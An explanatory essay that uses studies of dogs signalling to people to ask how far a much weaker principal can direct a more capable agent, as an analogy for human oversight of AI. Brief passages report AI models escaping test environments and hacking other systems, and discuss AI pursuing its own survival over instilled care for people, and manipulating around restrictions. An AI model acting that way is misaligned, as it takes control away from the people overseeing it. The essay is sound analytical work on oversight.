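# How Much a Far Less Capable Principal Can Direct a Far More Capable Agent: Evidence from Dogs and People

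## The question and what dogs can test

People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) expect to keep directing systems that outperform them. There are few past cases of a weaker party directing a much stronger one, and several of the best-studied involve animals. Pet dogs get people to do things for them. Guide dogs lead blind people through traffic, and detection dogs report explosives or drugs that their handlers cannot smell. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. In each case, one party wants something and relies on another, more capable in some respect, to get it.

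A dog wants to go into the garden but cannot open the door. It stands at the door, looks round at the person in the room and perhaps whines, and the person gets up and opens the door. When the same person takes the dog to the vet by car, the dog may shake, pull backwards on the lead and refuse to get out, but the person still takes it to the appointment.

The dog here is the *principal*, and the person is the *agent*, who is there to carry out the principal's wishes. The terms come from economics, where principal-agent theory deals with employers, shareholders and the people who work for them. These roles don't depend on ownership, so a person who opens the garden door for their dog is acting as the dog's agent even though they own it.

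*Direction* means that the principal's wishes affect what the agent does, and in the way the principal wanted. A person who opens the garden door at seven every morning may please the dog but is not under its direction, because the door would have opened even if the dog had wanted to stay in. When a dog doesn't want to see the vet, its wishes do affect what the person does, but not in the way it wanted. The person brings treats, carries the dog in, or looks for a gentler vet next time, and the visit still goes ahead. Direction therefore varies by subject, and the same dog can have a good deal of it over doors but almost none over medicine.

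*Legibility* is how well one party can tell what the other wants, knows or is about to do. A dog at a door is easy to read because there is little it could want there except to go through. *Mutual legibility* means that each party can read the other. At the vet's, legibility runs only one way. The person usually understands that the dog is reluctant and goes ahead anyway, but the dog cannot tell that the person has found a lump or that the visit will be over in twenty minutes.

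*Verification* is how the principal finds out whether the agent did what the principal wanted. A dog that wants a door opened can verify the result easily, by walking through. The benefit of a vaccination is that an illness never comes, so even a dog that somehow wanted that benefit could not check whether it had received it.

### Two kinds of gap

People are better than dogs at almost every task, though not at smelling. This is a *general capability gap*, and it means that a pet dog that gets its owner to do what it wants is a weak principal directing a strong agent. In a *specific capability gap*, one party is better at only one task. Guide dogs see kerbs and detection dogs smell explosives that their handlers cannot. The handler is more capable at nearly everything else, chooses where to go or what to search, and can retire a dog that works badly. The handler is therefore a weak principal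 only in the task that relies on the dog's sight or smell.

Arguments about AI sometimes move from one gap to the other. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out one argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. The systems can also make decisions that nobody handed over to them, because better judgement lets them manipulate situations. People then lose control of the future, and it goes badly by human standards. AI Impacts lists as a counterargument that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.

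The observation is fair, but most of the experience behind it concerns gaps in specific abilities. A chess program that beats its owner every time cannot do anything else to the owner. It is poor evidence about an agent that is also better at planning, reading people and getting around restrictions. The step about decisions that nobody handed over depends on those abilities.

Pet dogs provide evidence about the general gap in capability. They can test whether a much weaker party's wishes count for anything with an agent that is free to ignore them, and where the agent starts to overrule them. They cannot test whether a weak principal can supervise difficult work, because a dog mostly asks for things it can immediately see it has received, such as an open door, dinner or the ball under the sofa. They also cannot test whether a weaker party could build a stronger one and make it obedient, because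 dogs did not design people.

Guide and detection dogs supply some of what is missing, because the handler cannot inspect the crucial part of the work and has to rely on training, the dog's record and trials in which somebody else knows the answer. Since the handler has nearly every other advantage, failure in these cases would be discouraging, but success is harder to interpret. The people who set a trial can foresee far more than the dog can, and nobody can assume the same of people testing an agent cleverer than they are.

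No arrangement with dogs combines a generally superior agent with a principal that must rely on work it cannot inspect. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by AI Impacts, imagined a case that does. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply because the prize is large. He has no adult allies, and he cannot use interviews, work trials or references to tell an applicant who has his interests at heart from one who can merely appear reasonable. The story isolates the difficulty well, but because it is invented, it cannot show how often things would go badly for a child in that position. Real animals provide better evidence on that kind of question.

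### Hinton's claim

The best-known statement that less capable principals hardly ever direct more capable agents comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told CNN that there were "very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled" by a less intelligent one. Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* also reports his reasoning that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation, having learned it from them, and would get around any restrictions they imposed.

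By August 2025 Hinton was citing only one example, where he had earlier said "very few". At a conference in Las Vegas he described a mother controlled by her baby as "the only model we have" and urged companies to give AI something like maternal instincts, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He named the same example that December in an interview with Zhao (2025). In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he returned to a looser claim, "not many examples in nature". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he also compared the situation to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. On a podcast recounted in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked how many examples the host knew of, and the host answered "Zero".

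Whether there are few, one or no examples of a weaker party controlling a stronger one depends on what "control" means. If the weaker party's wishes only have to make a difference, the dog at the door is a very common example; the economist Tyler Cowen has also based an argument on dogs. If the weaker party has to get whatever it wants from the stronger one, neither the dog nor the baby qualifies. A crying baby gets milk and company, but it can't get out of an injection any more than a dog can.

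The scarcity of examples is weak evidence that less capable principals usually fail to direct more capable agents. Two parties of very unequal intelligence seldom have dealings in which the weaker could use the stronger's services, so examples would be rare even if weak principals usually succeeded when they tried. Showing that they usually fail would require counting the failed attempts too. The scarcity does mean that people who hope to direct much more capable AI have little precedent to draw on, which is a good reason to study the existing cases closely.

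Hinton's exception also depends more on the agent's care than on the principal's direction. According to TechCentral.ie, he would like AI to be a mother to people and not their assistant, since people can dismiss an assistant but not their mother. A mother looks after her baby's interests as she judges them, and the person driving to the vet does the same for the dog. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, Hinton said that people would not keep control of AI by outthinking it and had to make it care about them more than about itself (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Under this approach, people give up much of their direction of AI and try to make it benevolent instead.

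Nobody knows whether such an agent can be built. When a Canadian senator asked Hinton in February 2026 how a government might foster maternal instincts in AI, he replied, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* uses one of Hinton's own premises to argue that such instincts would fail. Hinton expects any capable AI to work out for itself that it must stay in existence, whereas care for people would be a preference instilled by training, and the essay predicts that the AI will choose survival when the two conflict. That does not quite follow, because on Hinton's account survival is a sub-goal, which the AI wants because it needs to survive to achieve its other goals. If care for people ranked high enough among those goals, survival would serve it. The difficulty is in instilling that care and finding out whether the AI has it.

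### States and companies

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, gives a different kind of counterexample to Hinton's claim. Nation states and large corporations pool the skills and knowledge of many people and do what no individual can. They are also dangerous, since a state can start a war. Yet people have guided them, imperfectly, to act mostly for human benefit. If this is right, the less capable routinely control the more capable in political life.

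Bowkis cautions that this control has worked only where a small number of people influenced one powerful body to apply penalties and rewards to another, and not always then. Examples include states imposing sanctions and the European Union legislating against social media companies over misinformation. A citizen with a grievance against an oil company can do little alone, but enough citizens may get a government to act, and the government may change what the company does. The weak principal in these cases relies on a strong ally, which Cotra's eight-year-old does not have.

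Hinton's testimony to the Senate of Canada committee describes the same route. He said big energy companies could get governments to do what they wanted until the public began to understand climate change and put pressure on politicians, which then offset the companies' influence. He would like regulation to go further, so that companies could make a lot of money only by doing things that are good for people. At present, people have written company law in a way that does not favour the public in general. As Hinton complained on the podcast, it makes firms try to maximise profits for shareholders and contains no matching requirement not to wipe out human beings.

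The reply may carry over to AI only in part, because states and companies consist of people. A ministry can do far more than a citizen, but any one official in it differs from the citizen in ability only as much as one person can differ from another. Officials think at human speed and talk in words the citizen understands. They also leak, resign and fear prosecution, so outsiders can find out what the ministry is doing and sometimes stop it through the people inside. If every part of an agent were more capable than its principal, the principal would have no such ways to find out what it was doing or stop it.

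States also need people, which gives people some control over them. Hinton told the Senate of Canada committee that if AI can do any normal human job, human beings will no longer have value as labour. He also agreed with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, that people who pay no tax will not get proper representation. That is too strong as a general rule, since democracies give the vote to many adults who pay no income tax, but those democracies still depend on human work. If Duvenaud is even partly right, capable AI could weaken people's control over their own governments, which they would need as allies to control AI in the way Bowkis describes. States and companies disprove the claim that the less capable never control the more capable, but only for agents that are made up of people and depend on people for their upkeep.

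### Five questions

The dog, the baby and the voter get their way under very different conditions, and a tally of successes would hide this. We can tell the cases apart by asking five questions.

1. What can the principal ask for? A dog can ask for the door in front of it. It has no way of asking a person to move next Tuesday's appointment. A voter can ask for anything that language can express, though a ballot paper conveys very little of it.

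2. How does the agent find out what the principal wants? The person in the room watches the dog and guesses, helped by years of living with it. A guide dog has learned a set of commands. A misunderstanding and a refusal can look the same from outside, so this question has to come before any judgement about obedience.

3. How does the principal check? The dog walks through the open door. The handler of a detection dog that passes a suitcase without reacting cannot tell, from that alone, a clean suitcase from a missed bomb.

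4. What happens when interests conflict? The door is no test, because opening it costs the person a few seconds. Even the vet is a mild one: the visit goes against the dog's wishes and, if the person has judged well, serves its interests. An owner who can no longer afford the dog is a harder case, since there the agent gains by letting the principal down.

5. Who set the terms? People bred dogs and decide whether to keep one, so a pet dog gets its way inside an arrangement that its agent's side made. With guide and detection dogs, people are the principals and also set the terms. No baby arranged for its mother to care about it. In the case of AI the weaker party is, for now, the one doing the designing, and Hinton rests what hope he has on that: people might manage to make AI care about them, he told Egan, "because we're still in control".

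## A pet dog asks a person for help

A person can easily tell what a dog at the garden door wants. The dog has a harder task if a visitor puts its ball on a high shelf while the person is out of the room. It then has to show the person both that it wants something and where the thing is.

Miklósi, Polgárdi and Topál (2000), in *Intentional behaviour in dog-human communication*, tested this situation in an experiment that many researchers have since repeated. The dog watches someone hide food or a favourite toy out of its reach. The owner, who did not see the hiding, comes in, and the researchers record where the dog looks and what sounds it makes. They also observed dogs alone with the hidden object, and dogs with their owner but no object, because looks alone are weak evidence that a dog is asking for help. A hungry dog will stare at food with nobody there to fetch it, and a sociable dog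 will look at its owner when there is no food.

Dogs looked at the hiding place more when the owner was in the room, and at the owner more when there was something to fetch. When both were there, the dogs showed a new behaviour called *gaze alternation*, looking from the hiding place to the owner, or the reverse, within two seconds. They barked or whined only while looking at one or the other. Miklósi and colleagues described the behaviour as *showing*, meaning an action that draws a person's attention to the dog and also directs it to an object or place. Showing needs both parts because a bark alone doesn't indicate the hiding place, and looking there helps only if someone is watching the dog.

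The control with an owner but no object is the more informative one for gaze alternation, because the dogs could have looked back and forth between the owner and the empty hiding place, and they did not. Dogs alone with their food had no owner to look at. The gaze alternation could still have been accidental, since a dog that looks often at two things will sometimes look at one straight after the other, and the dogs looked at both most when the owner and the object were there together.

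### Tests of intention

A dog communicates intentionally, in the sense used here, if it acts in order to get a person to do something. A dog that is merely excited may also get its ball back, if the person notices the excitement and works out the cause. To tell intentional communication from excitement, researchers have used criteria that psychologists devised in the 1970s for infants who could not yet talk, and later applied to chimpanzees.

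Savalli, Ades and Gaunet (2014) tested all the criteria on the same 29 dogs in *Are Dogs Able to Communicate with Their Owners about a Desirable Food*. A helper put the dog's favourite food on one of two shelves, visible but out of reach, and the researchers recorded the next thirty seconds. In some trials the owner was missing, the food was missing, or the owner stood with their back to it. In others, the owner gave the dog all of the food, half of it, or a vegetable it disliked, usually scarlet eggplant or okra, at the end of the thirty seconds.

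The dogs looked at the food more when their owner was there, as would be expected if looking was a signal. The typical dog spent 26% of the time looking at the food when its owner was there and 12% when the dog was alone. With the owner there, it looked back and forth between the owner and the food three times in the thirty seconds. When the helper had taken the food away, it hardly ever looked back and forth between the owner and the empty shelf.

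The dogs also took account of whether the owner could see them. They alternated their gaze much less with an owner's back than with an owner's face, and they spent more time on the side of the room the owner was now facing. They did not bark more to make the owner turn round, perhaps because owners discourage barking.

Persistence means continuing to ask until the request succeeds. Dogs looked back and forth between the food and their owner less after receiving all of the food, but carried on after receiving only half. After receiving a vegetable they disliked, they kept looking at the food they wanted, but there was weaker evidence that they kept looking back and forth between it and their owner.

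The evidence is weakest for the remaining criterion, elaboration, which means trying something different when the first attempt fails. Dogs that had received half the food or the vegetable kept combining signals, such as looking at the food while pawing at the shelf. But new behaviours were not reliably more common after a failure. They appeared in 45% of dogs after half the food, and in 31% both after the vegetable and after complete success. Savalli and colleagues suggest that the dogs may already have used all the signals they had. If so, this limits a dog as a principal, because a person who brings the wrong thing learns from the dog's persistence that they have made a mistake, but not what the mistake was.

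The researchers chose dogs whose owners described them as beggars. They rehearsed the routine with each dog until it looked at its owner as soon as the food was on the shelf, which took eleven repetitions on average. The dogs could have learned part of this behaviour from that day's rehearsals.

In *Showing Behaviour in One Hundred and One Dogs*, Commauda, Maglieri and colleagues (2026) tested 101 pets of 43 breeds in the dogs' own homes, without such rehearsals. Three pots sat on furniture out of the dog's reach, and the owner did not know whether any of them held food. The dogs alternated their gaze between the owner and a pot more when the pot held food than when the same pot was empty. They also looked at the food for longer when the owner was there than when they were alone. The core of the behaviour therefore does not depend on rehearsals. Unlike the dogs in the Savalli experiment,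 these dogs did not look at the owner for longer when there was food, and the rehearsals may account for that difference.

### Does the person find the toy?

A dog directs a person only if its signals change what the person does. Henschel, Winters and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs*, with thirty dogs and their owners over eight rounds each. While the owner was outside, an experimenter shut the dog's toy in one of four small boxes on the windowsills. The owner came back and sat in a chair for a minute, where they could talk to the dog, and marked on a form which box they thought held the toy. They then had up to another minute to walk around before opening a box.

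Owners picked the right box 54% of the time from the chair and 60% of the time once they could move around, compared with 25% expected by chance. These figures slightly overstate how well the owners did, because some of the larger dogs could reach the boxes and got the toy out themselves, which counted as a correct choice. Owners did better when the boxes were 90 centimetres apart than when they were 17 centimetres apart.

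Owners were much more likely to find the toy when a larger share of the dog's signaling was directed at the right box, but that share was often low. The most common signal, standing near a box while looking at the owner, indicated the right box only 29% of the time. Looking back and forth between a box and the owner was right 38% of the time. Jumping up at a box while barking or whining was rare, but it was right 68% of the time, and owners followed it in 77% of cases. Owners who found the toy usually had to interpret many poor signals and a few good ones.

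The owners could also make things worse. Henschel and colleagues counted how often each owner looked, pointed, talked or called the dog's name. Overall, this had no detectable effect on the dog's accuracy, but when the boxes were far apart, dogs whose owners did these things more showed the right box less. The researchers describe the harm as general, but they found it only in that condition. They also did not assign owners to be busy or quiet, so the link might have another cause. Their explanation is still plausible. Owners often pointed at a box and asked "Is it here?", and dogs tend to follow a pointing hand even when they have seen that the food is elsewhere. An agent trying to find out what its principal wants can change the answer by the way it asks.

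An experiment with two cabinets supports the same conclusion. In *When the owner does not know* (Prato-Previde, Pedretti and colleagues, 2023), owners read and ignored the dog for a minute, then looked at it for thirty seconds and asked whether there was anything interesting in the room. The dogs looked at the cabinet with the food less during the questions than while the owner was ignoring them. Even so, the owners of 16 out of 17 puppies and 9 out of 13 adult dogs could say where the food was. When the dog had spent the minute alone and the owner came in only for the last thirty seconds, 10 of the 30 owners could. In that case, the dogs spent much of the time looking at the returning owner and wagging their tails.

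Owners did worst in the study of 101 dogs. Commauda and colleagues told them to ignore the dog and not look at it, and had them wear a surgical mask. Afterwards, the owners' estimated success rate at telling that there was food in the room was about 15% when the dog had looked at the right pot and 13% when it hadn't. The dogs had signalled much as dogs do in other experiments, but the owners had agreed not to watch. The studies differ in other ways too, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A dog can't make a person read its signals, though, so any direction it has over the person depends on the person's willingness to pay attention.

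### What a gesture tells the owner

In these experiments the person usually knows that the dog wants food or a toy and only has to find out where it is. At home the person also has to work out what the dog wants. Worsley and O’Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, asked the owners of 37 dogs to film their dogs with a phone whenever the dogs seemed to want something. The researchers judged what a dog had wanted by what made it stop asking. If it stopped pawing when the owner opened the door, they counted the pawing as a request to open the door.

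This gave 242 bouts of communication and four common requests, which the researchers worded as "Scratch me!", "Give me food/drink", "Open the door" and "Get my toy/bone". They excluded play, because gestures can have other meanings in play, and three rarer outcomes that occurred seven times in total. To count as a gesture, a movement had to be directed at something, aimed at a person and incapable of achieving the goal by itself. It also had to get a voluntary response and show signs of intention, such as persistence. Nineteen gestures met these criteria, including rolling over, licking, resting the front paws on a person and throwing a toy forward. The most common was the head turn, also known as gaze alternation. Of the 37 dogs, 35 used it, and in 96% of cases the dog looked at the person, then at the thing it seemed to want, then back at the person.

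A single gesture turns out to be a rather vague request. The counts in the study allow a rough calculation of how vague, using the *bit*, the unit in which information theory measures uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. If a dog made four requests equally often, two such questions would settle which one it meant ("Is it food or the door?" and then "Is it food?"), so the owner would start with two bits of uncertainty. If some requests are more common than others, the owner can guess better from the start and the uncertainty is lower. The general formula is

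H = Σ p × log₂(1/p),

where p is the share of each request and the sum runs over all of them.

Worsley and O'Hara recorded 1,016 gestures that fully met the standard: 190 for scratching, 349 for food or drink, 221 for the door and 256 for a toy. The shares are 0.19, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.25, so the formula gives 0.45 + 0.53 + 0.48 + 0.50, or about 1.96 bits. This is the uncertainty of someone who knows that the dog has gestured but not which of the four things it wants.

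Now suppose the person sees that it was a head turn. Of the 381 head turns, 20 were for scratching, 195 for food or drink, 110 for the door and 56 for a toy, which leaves 0.22 + 0.49 + 0.52 + 0.41, or about 1.64 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the head turn therefore removes only about 0.3 bits. The person's best guess is food or drink in either case, and it would be right 34% of the time without the head turn and 51% with it.

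| Gesture | Scratch | Food or drink | Door | Toy | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 19 | 190 | 349 | 221 | 256 | 1.96 |
| Touching with a paw | 32 | 43 | 35 | 98 | 1.83 |
| Head turn | 20 | 195 | 110 | 56 | 1.64 |
| Pushing the head under something | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 | 0.35 |
| Rolling over | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the rarer gestures are much clearer. A dog that rolls over wants a scratch, and one that pushes its head under something nearly always wants a toy. Both are easy to read because the dog presents the stomach it wants scratched, or gets as close as it can to the ball under the sofa. Averaged over all nineteen gestures, weighted by how often the dogs used each, one gesture gives the person just under half a bit of information, about a quarter of what they need to know.

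The calculation ignores what the dog was looking at, so it counts a head turn towards the fridge and one towards the back door as the same gesture, although an owner would tell them apart. It also treats each gesture alone, when a bout contained about four on average. The person can also use the place, the time of day, the empty bowl and the habits of that particular dog. Together, these clues are usually enough to work out what the dog wants. When owners watched their own videos and labelled what the dog had wanted, their labels matched the researchers' 97.6% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence because both had seen how the bout ended, but the researchers had little trouble even though they did not live with the dogs.

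The study cannot show how often dogs fail to get their message across, because owners filmed only what they recognised as a request, and a movement that brought no response did not count as a gesture. Filming also slowed the owners' responses, which may be why the dogs used so many gestures in a row.

Dogs make modest requests for things they want for themselves, and a person can usually grant one within a minute. It is much less clear whether dogs will also point out what only the person needs. Asking is also easier when the thing is in sight. In the experiment by Savalli and colleagues, when the helper carried the food out of the room, dogs looked at the exit door for about as long as they had looked at the food on its shelf. But they looked back and forth between the door and the owner only about once in thirty seconds, compared with three times for food the owner could reach. The dogs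 may have learned that asking for food outside the room does not work. A dog also has few ways to be more specific about something that neither it nor its owner can see, unless the owner has taught it to use something like word buttons.

### Ignorant owners and a competitor

A person who saw where a toy was hidden needs less help finding it than one who did not. Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues (2025), in *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, tested whether dogs respond to this difference. An earlier experiment had found that they do, but the owners who knew where the toy was had also played with the dog and hidden the toy. The dogs might simply have been more excited when their owner had not taken part.

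In the new version, 21 dogs watched an experimenter put a piece of sausage into one of three boxes hanging 170 centimetres above the ground. The owner either watched silently from the entrance or waited outside, then sat down and did nothing for a minute. Dogs looked at the box with the sausage about as often in both cases, but they showed it more often to an owner who had been outside. They did this by looking or going between the box and the owner. They also looked for longer at an owner who had been outside, so a little of the extra showing could still have been accidental.

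The second experiment gave 23 dogs a reason not to reveal where food was hidden. Each dog met two women at a bowl of sausages. One always gave it the sausage, and the other always ate the sausage herself. Before the main test, each dog had to choose the generous woman in at least three out of four trials, and every dog did so within three attempts. The owner then hid a piece of sausage in one of the three hanging boxes while the dog watched, and left. One of the women came in, sat for a minute and went to the box where she thought the food was. If the generous woman found the sausage, she gave it to the dog, while the other woman ate it if she found it.

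The dogs showed the right box more often to the woman who shared, and an empty box more often to the woman who ate the sausage. On the first day of testing, they had looked at the right box about as often, and at the woman for about as long, whichever woman was in the room. So neither accidental pairs of looks nor greater excitement at seeing the woman who shared can easily explain the result.

Heberlein and colleagues go further and conclude that the dogs misled the competitor. Most of the dogs that showed her an empty box favoured one empty box over the other places, as they would if they were sending her there. But the researchers counted a dog as a misleader even if it showed an empty box once and did nothing else. A possible simpler explanation is that the dogs merely held back from the box with the sausage when the competitor was there. They looked at the three boxes about as often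 in total with one woman as with the other, so holding back would have meant more looks at the empty boxes, and some of those would have come just before or after a look at her.

Misleading the competitor did not get the dog any food, since nobody gave it the sausage she had failed to find. The researchers suggest that the dog may have expected its owner to do so at first, or that dogs dislike seeing someone else get food when they get none, which would give the dog a reason to keep the sausage from her even if it got nothing. It is safer to conclude that dogs adjust what they show a person to what that person is likely to do with it, and so can avoid revealing food to someone they couldn't stop from taking it.

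### The explanation from learning

A dog could do all of this without any idea of what a person knows. Every pet dog has often looked at people and shelves, and has sometimes got food as a result. It may have learned that showing works best when its owner was out of the room while something interesting happened. A dog following that rule would behave just like the dogs in the first of the two sausage experiments, and Heberlein and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation for that experiment. They think it is much less likely for the second, because the dogs had learned about the two women at a bowl rather than at the boxes, and had probably never before asked a stranger for food and watched her eat it.

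Prato-Previde and colleagues found no difference in showing between puppies of four to six months and adults of two to eleven years, although they had expected the puppies to be worse. This only rules out slow learning, because the puppies had already lived with their owners for two to four months, which is plenty of time to learn how to get food from a person. The gesture study also fits with learning. Dogs that lived with more people used a wider range of gestures, as they might if different gestures worked on different people, although the effect was only just statistically significant.

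The dispute matters less for the dog's power to direct a person than for the study of animal minds, because a dog that has learned by trial and error how to get the ball down from the shelf still gets it. Understanding would matter when the usual signal fails or the situation is new, and the weak evidence for elaboration suggests that dogs have trouble in those cases.

For thousands of years, people have bred dogs to work with them, which might also explain showing. However, Commauda and colleagues found no differences in gaze alternation among seven breed groups, or between dogs with short and long heads. Some groups contained only ten dogs, so the study could have missed small differences. Henschel and colleagues point out that hand-raised wolves have done as well as dogs in a showing task.

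Evidence from pigs suggests that living with people is not enough either. *Out-of-reach rewards elicit human-oriented referential communicative behaviours in family dogs* (Pérez Fraga, Morvai and colleagues, 2023) describes the hidden-food test with 13 young dogs and 11 young pigs that had grown up in families from about eight weeks of age. When there was no food, the pigs paid as much attention to their owners as the dogs did. When there was food, the dogs looked back and forth between the owner and the boxes more, while the pigs did not, and spent their time on the boxes instead. Pigs have poor eyesight and stiff necks, and seldom use visual signals with one another, which may be why they did not use them with people. The animals could also push at the boxes, so the pigs may have kept trying to get the food themselves instead of turning to a person as the dogs did.

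## How well dogs and people understand each other

Context, such as the place and the time of day, helps people understand most of a dog's requests. It also lets them decide what a dog wants without giving the dog much attention.

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, of Arizona State University, tested how people judge a dog's feelings. Molinaro filmed her father with his dog, Oliver. Some clips showed Oliver with something the researchers expected him to like, such as praise, a treat or his lead, and others with something they expected him to dislike, such as a mild scolding, a cat or a vacuum cleaner. They also made a version of the clips that showed only Oliver on a black background. According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, 400 students rated how Oliver felt. They could tell the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones when they saw the whole scene, but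 their average ratings did not separate the two when they saw only Oliver.

For a second experiment, the researchers combined Oliver's reaction to one thing with a scene containing another. In one clip he seemed to be looking at a toy, when he had been looking at a vacuum cleaner. Another 513 people rated these clips, and their ratings followed the scene. In ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025), Molinaro says viewers called Oliver agitated when the clip showed a vacuum cleaner, and happy when the same footage of him came with a lead. Viewers do not seem to have noticed that they were relying on the scene. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports that when the researchers asked which cues they had used, viewers chose the situation less often than any other answer (it gives slightly smaller samples, of 383 and 485). Molinaro's father, who had acted in the clips,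 also got them wrong.

Both experiments used the same dog, Oliver. Zsófia Virányi, who studies dogs at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna, told Science News that the results mainly show how people read Oliver, and that floppy-eared dogs are harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears. The researchers kept the unpleasant situations mild for ethical reasons, and South Seattle Emerald's *Dogs are 'Man's Best Friend,' but Can We Ever Truly Know* (2025) reports that they suggested people may read dogs better in more extreme situations.

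The standard of correctness is also a problem. Molinaro and Wynne had no separate measure of what Oliver felt, so they used the situation to decide which clips showed a happy dog. If he looks much the same when he sees a toy and when he sees a vacuum cleaner, viewers could not have done better by watching him more closely. The second experiment is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that people judge the dog's feelings by the scene while believing that they are watching the dog.

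Judging a dog's feelings from its situation is usually sensible, since most dogs do like treats. It fails when the dog's reaction is unusual or the cause is out of sight. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* gives the example of a dog whose fear or pain a person may miss because nothing nearby explains it. Someone who sees a lead and concludes that the dog wants a walk will conclude the same on a day when its hip hurts. On most days that dog gets what it wants, but only because the person has guessed correctly. It isn't directing the person, just as a dog isn't directing anyone when its garden door opens at seven every morning.

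### Mood, experience and upbringing

In the experiments with Oliver, people who were already in a better mood tended to rate him happier. They may have been projecting their own feelings onto the dog, or cheerful people may simply give higher ratings. To find out which, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) changed people's moods in *Paw-spective shift*. They showed students seven pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photographs, and then nine clips of three dogs on a black background. Each dog appeared once with something it liked, once with something it disliked and once at rest.

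In the first experiment, 291 students saw photographs of people, faces, landscapes and objects. The photographs changed the students' moods a great deal but had no detectable effect on how the students rated the dogs. In the second, 296 students saw photographs of dogs. The ratings changed, but in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. Students who had seen the pleasant dog photographs rated the dogs in the clips as less happy than students who had seen the unpleasant ones did.

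This effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and it was clearest for the dogs at rest. It might arise because a resting dog looks gloomy to someone who has just seen several delighted dogs, but Molinaro and Wynne point out that earlier research on such comparisons predicts the opposite effect when the things people compare are so alike. Neither experiment supports the idea that people simply see their own mood in a dog.

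Experience has a much larger effect, at least on recognising fear. Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012), in *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, showed 2,163 people videos of dogs in everyday situations. Dog behaviour professionals had already classified the dogs as happy or fearful. Viewers identified the happy dogs correctly about nine times in ten, whatever their experience with dogs. Their accuracy on the fearful dogs varied far more with experience, as these percentages show.

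| Viewers | Fearful | Happy | Angry | Sad | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never owned a dog, little or no experience | 35 | 17 | 13 | 8 | 28 |
| Owners, past or present | 60 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Professionals, under ten years | 72 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Professionals, ten years or more | 72 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

People with little experience of dogs mistook a frightened dog for a happy one about one time in six. More experienced viewers based their judgments on more of the dog's body and were especially likely to mention its ears. Since dog professionals also decided which answers counted as correct, part of the increase in accuracy with experience may come from a shared way of describing dogs. But accuracy rose most between people who had never had a dog and ordinary owners. The effect of experience also remained when Wan and colleagues left out everyone who had read about dog body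 language or learned about it from a teacher or a video.

In the experiments with Oliver, however, viewers with more dog experience were less likely to recognise his negative states. People more familiar with dogs also rated him as happier in general, according to South Seattle Emerald. The viewers were mostly students, and a student who grew up with a contented pet may have learned to expect contented dogs, whereas a trainer or vet sees many frightened ones.

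How well people recognise dogs' emotions also depends on where they grew up. In *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019) showed 89 adults photographs of dogs, chimpanzees and people. Some of the adults were non-Muslim Europeans, with or without a dog. The rest were Muslims without dogs who lived in Morocco, or who had moved to Europe from a mainly Muslim country at least three years before. In such countries, people in traditional communities often regard dogs as impure and seldom keep them as part of the family. The non-Muslim Europeans, whether or not they owned a dog, recognised dogs' emotions better than both the Muslims in Morocco and those who had lived in Europe for several years.

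The Muslim participants also did worse with the human faces, which all belonged to white actors, so the test itself may partly explain why they did worse with dogs. The groups did not differ on chimpanzees, but everyone found those hard. Amici and colleagues also tested 77 children aged five and six, in Europe and Morocco, and found no effect of experience. The children recognised anger in dogs as well as they did in people.

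Chimpanzees are people's closest living relatives, yet people read dogs' faces better. *Comparing emotion inferences from dogs (Canis familiaris), panins (Pan troglodytes/Pan paniscus)* reports the same ranking and attributes it to people's greater exposure to dogs. Intelligence does not seem to help much without that exposure. Dog trainers recognise fear in dogs about twice as often as people who have never lived with a dog, and there is no reason to think the trainers are far more intelligent. People can learn to read dogs because they are intelligent, but they still have to spend time with dogs and look at them. An agent that is far more capable than its principal could therefore misread it badly, and believe it had based its reading on the principal's behaviour when it had based it on something else.

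### Word buttons

Some owners try to give their dog clearer signals to use, instead of learning to read the ones it already has. They buy a soundboard, a set of large floor buttons that each play a recorded word, usually in the owner's voice. To teach the word "outside", for example, the owner presses its button and then opens the door. When the dog presses a button, even by accident, the owner responds the same way. Soundboards became popular after the press covered a blog by Christina Hunger, a speech therapist, in 2019. *Talking Dogs*, a 2024 critique of the trend, reports that Bunny, a sheepadoodle whose owner films their button "conversations", has 8.6 million followers on TikTok.

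In principle, buttons could carry much more information than gestures. An average gesture gives the owner about half a bit. If a dog used four buttons equally often and never pressed one by mistake, each press would carry two bits. With sixteen buttons, each press would carry four bits. How much real dogs convey depends on whether they know what the buttons do.

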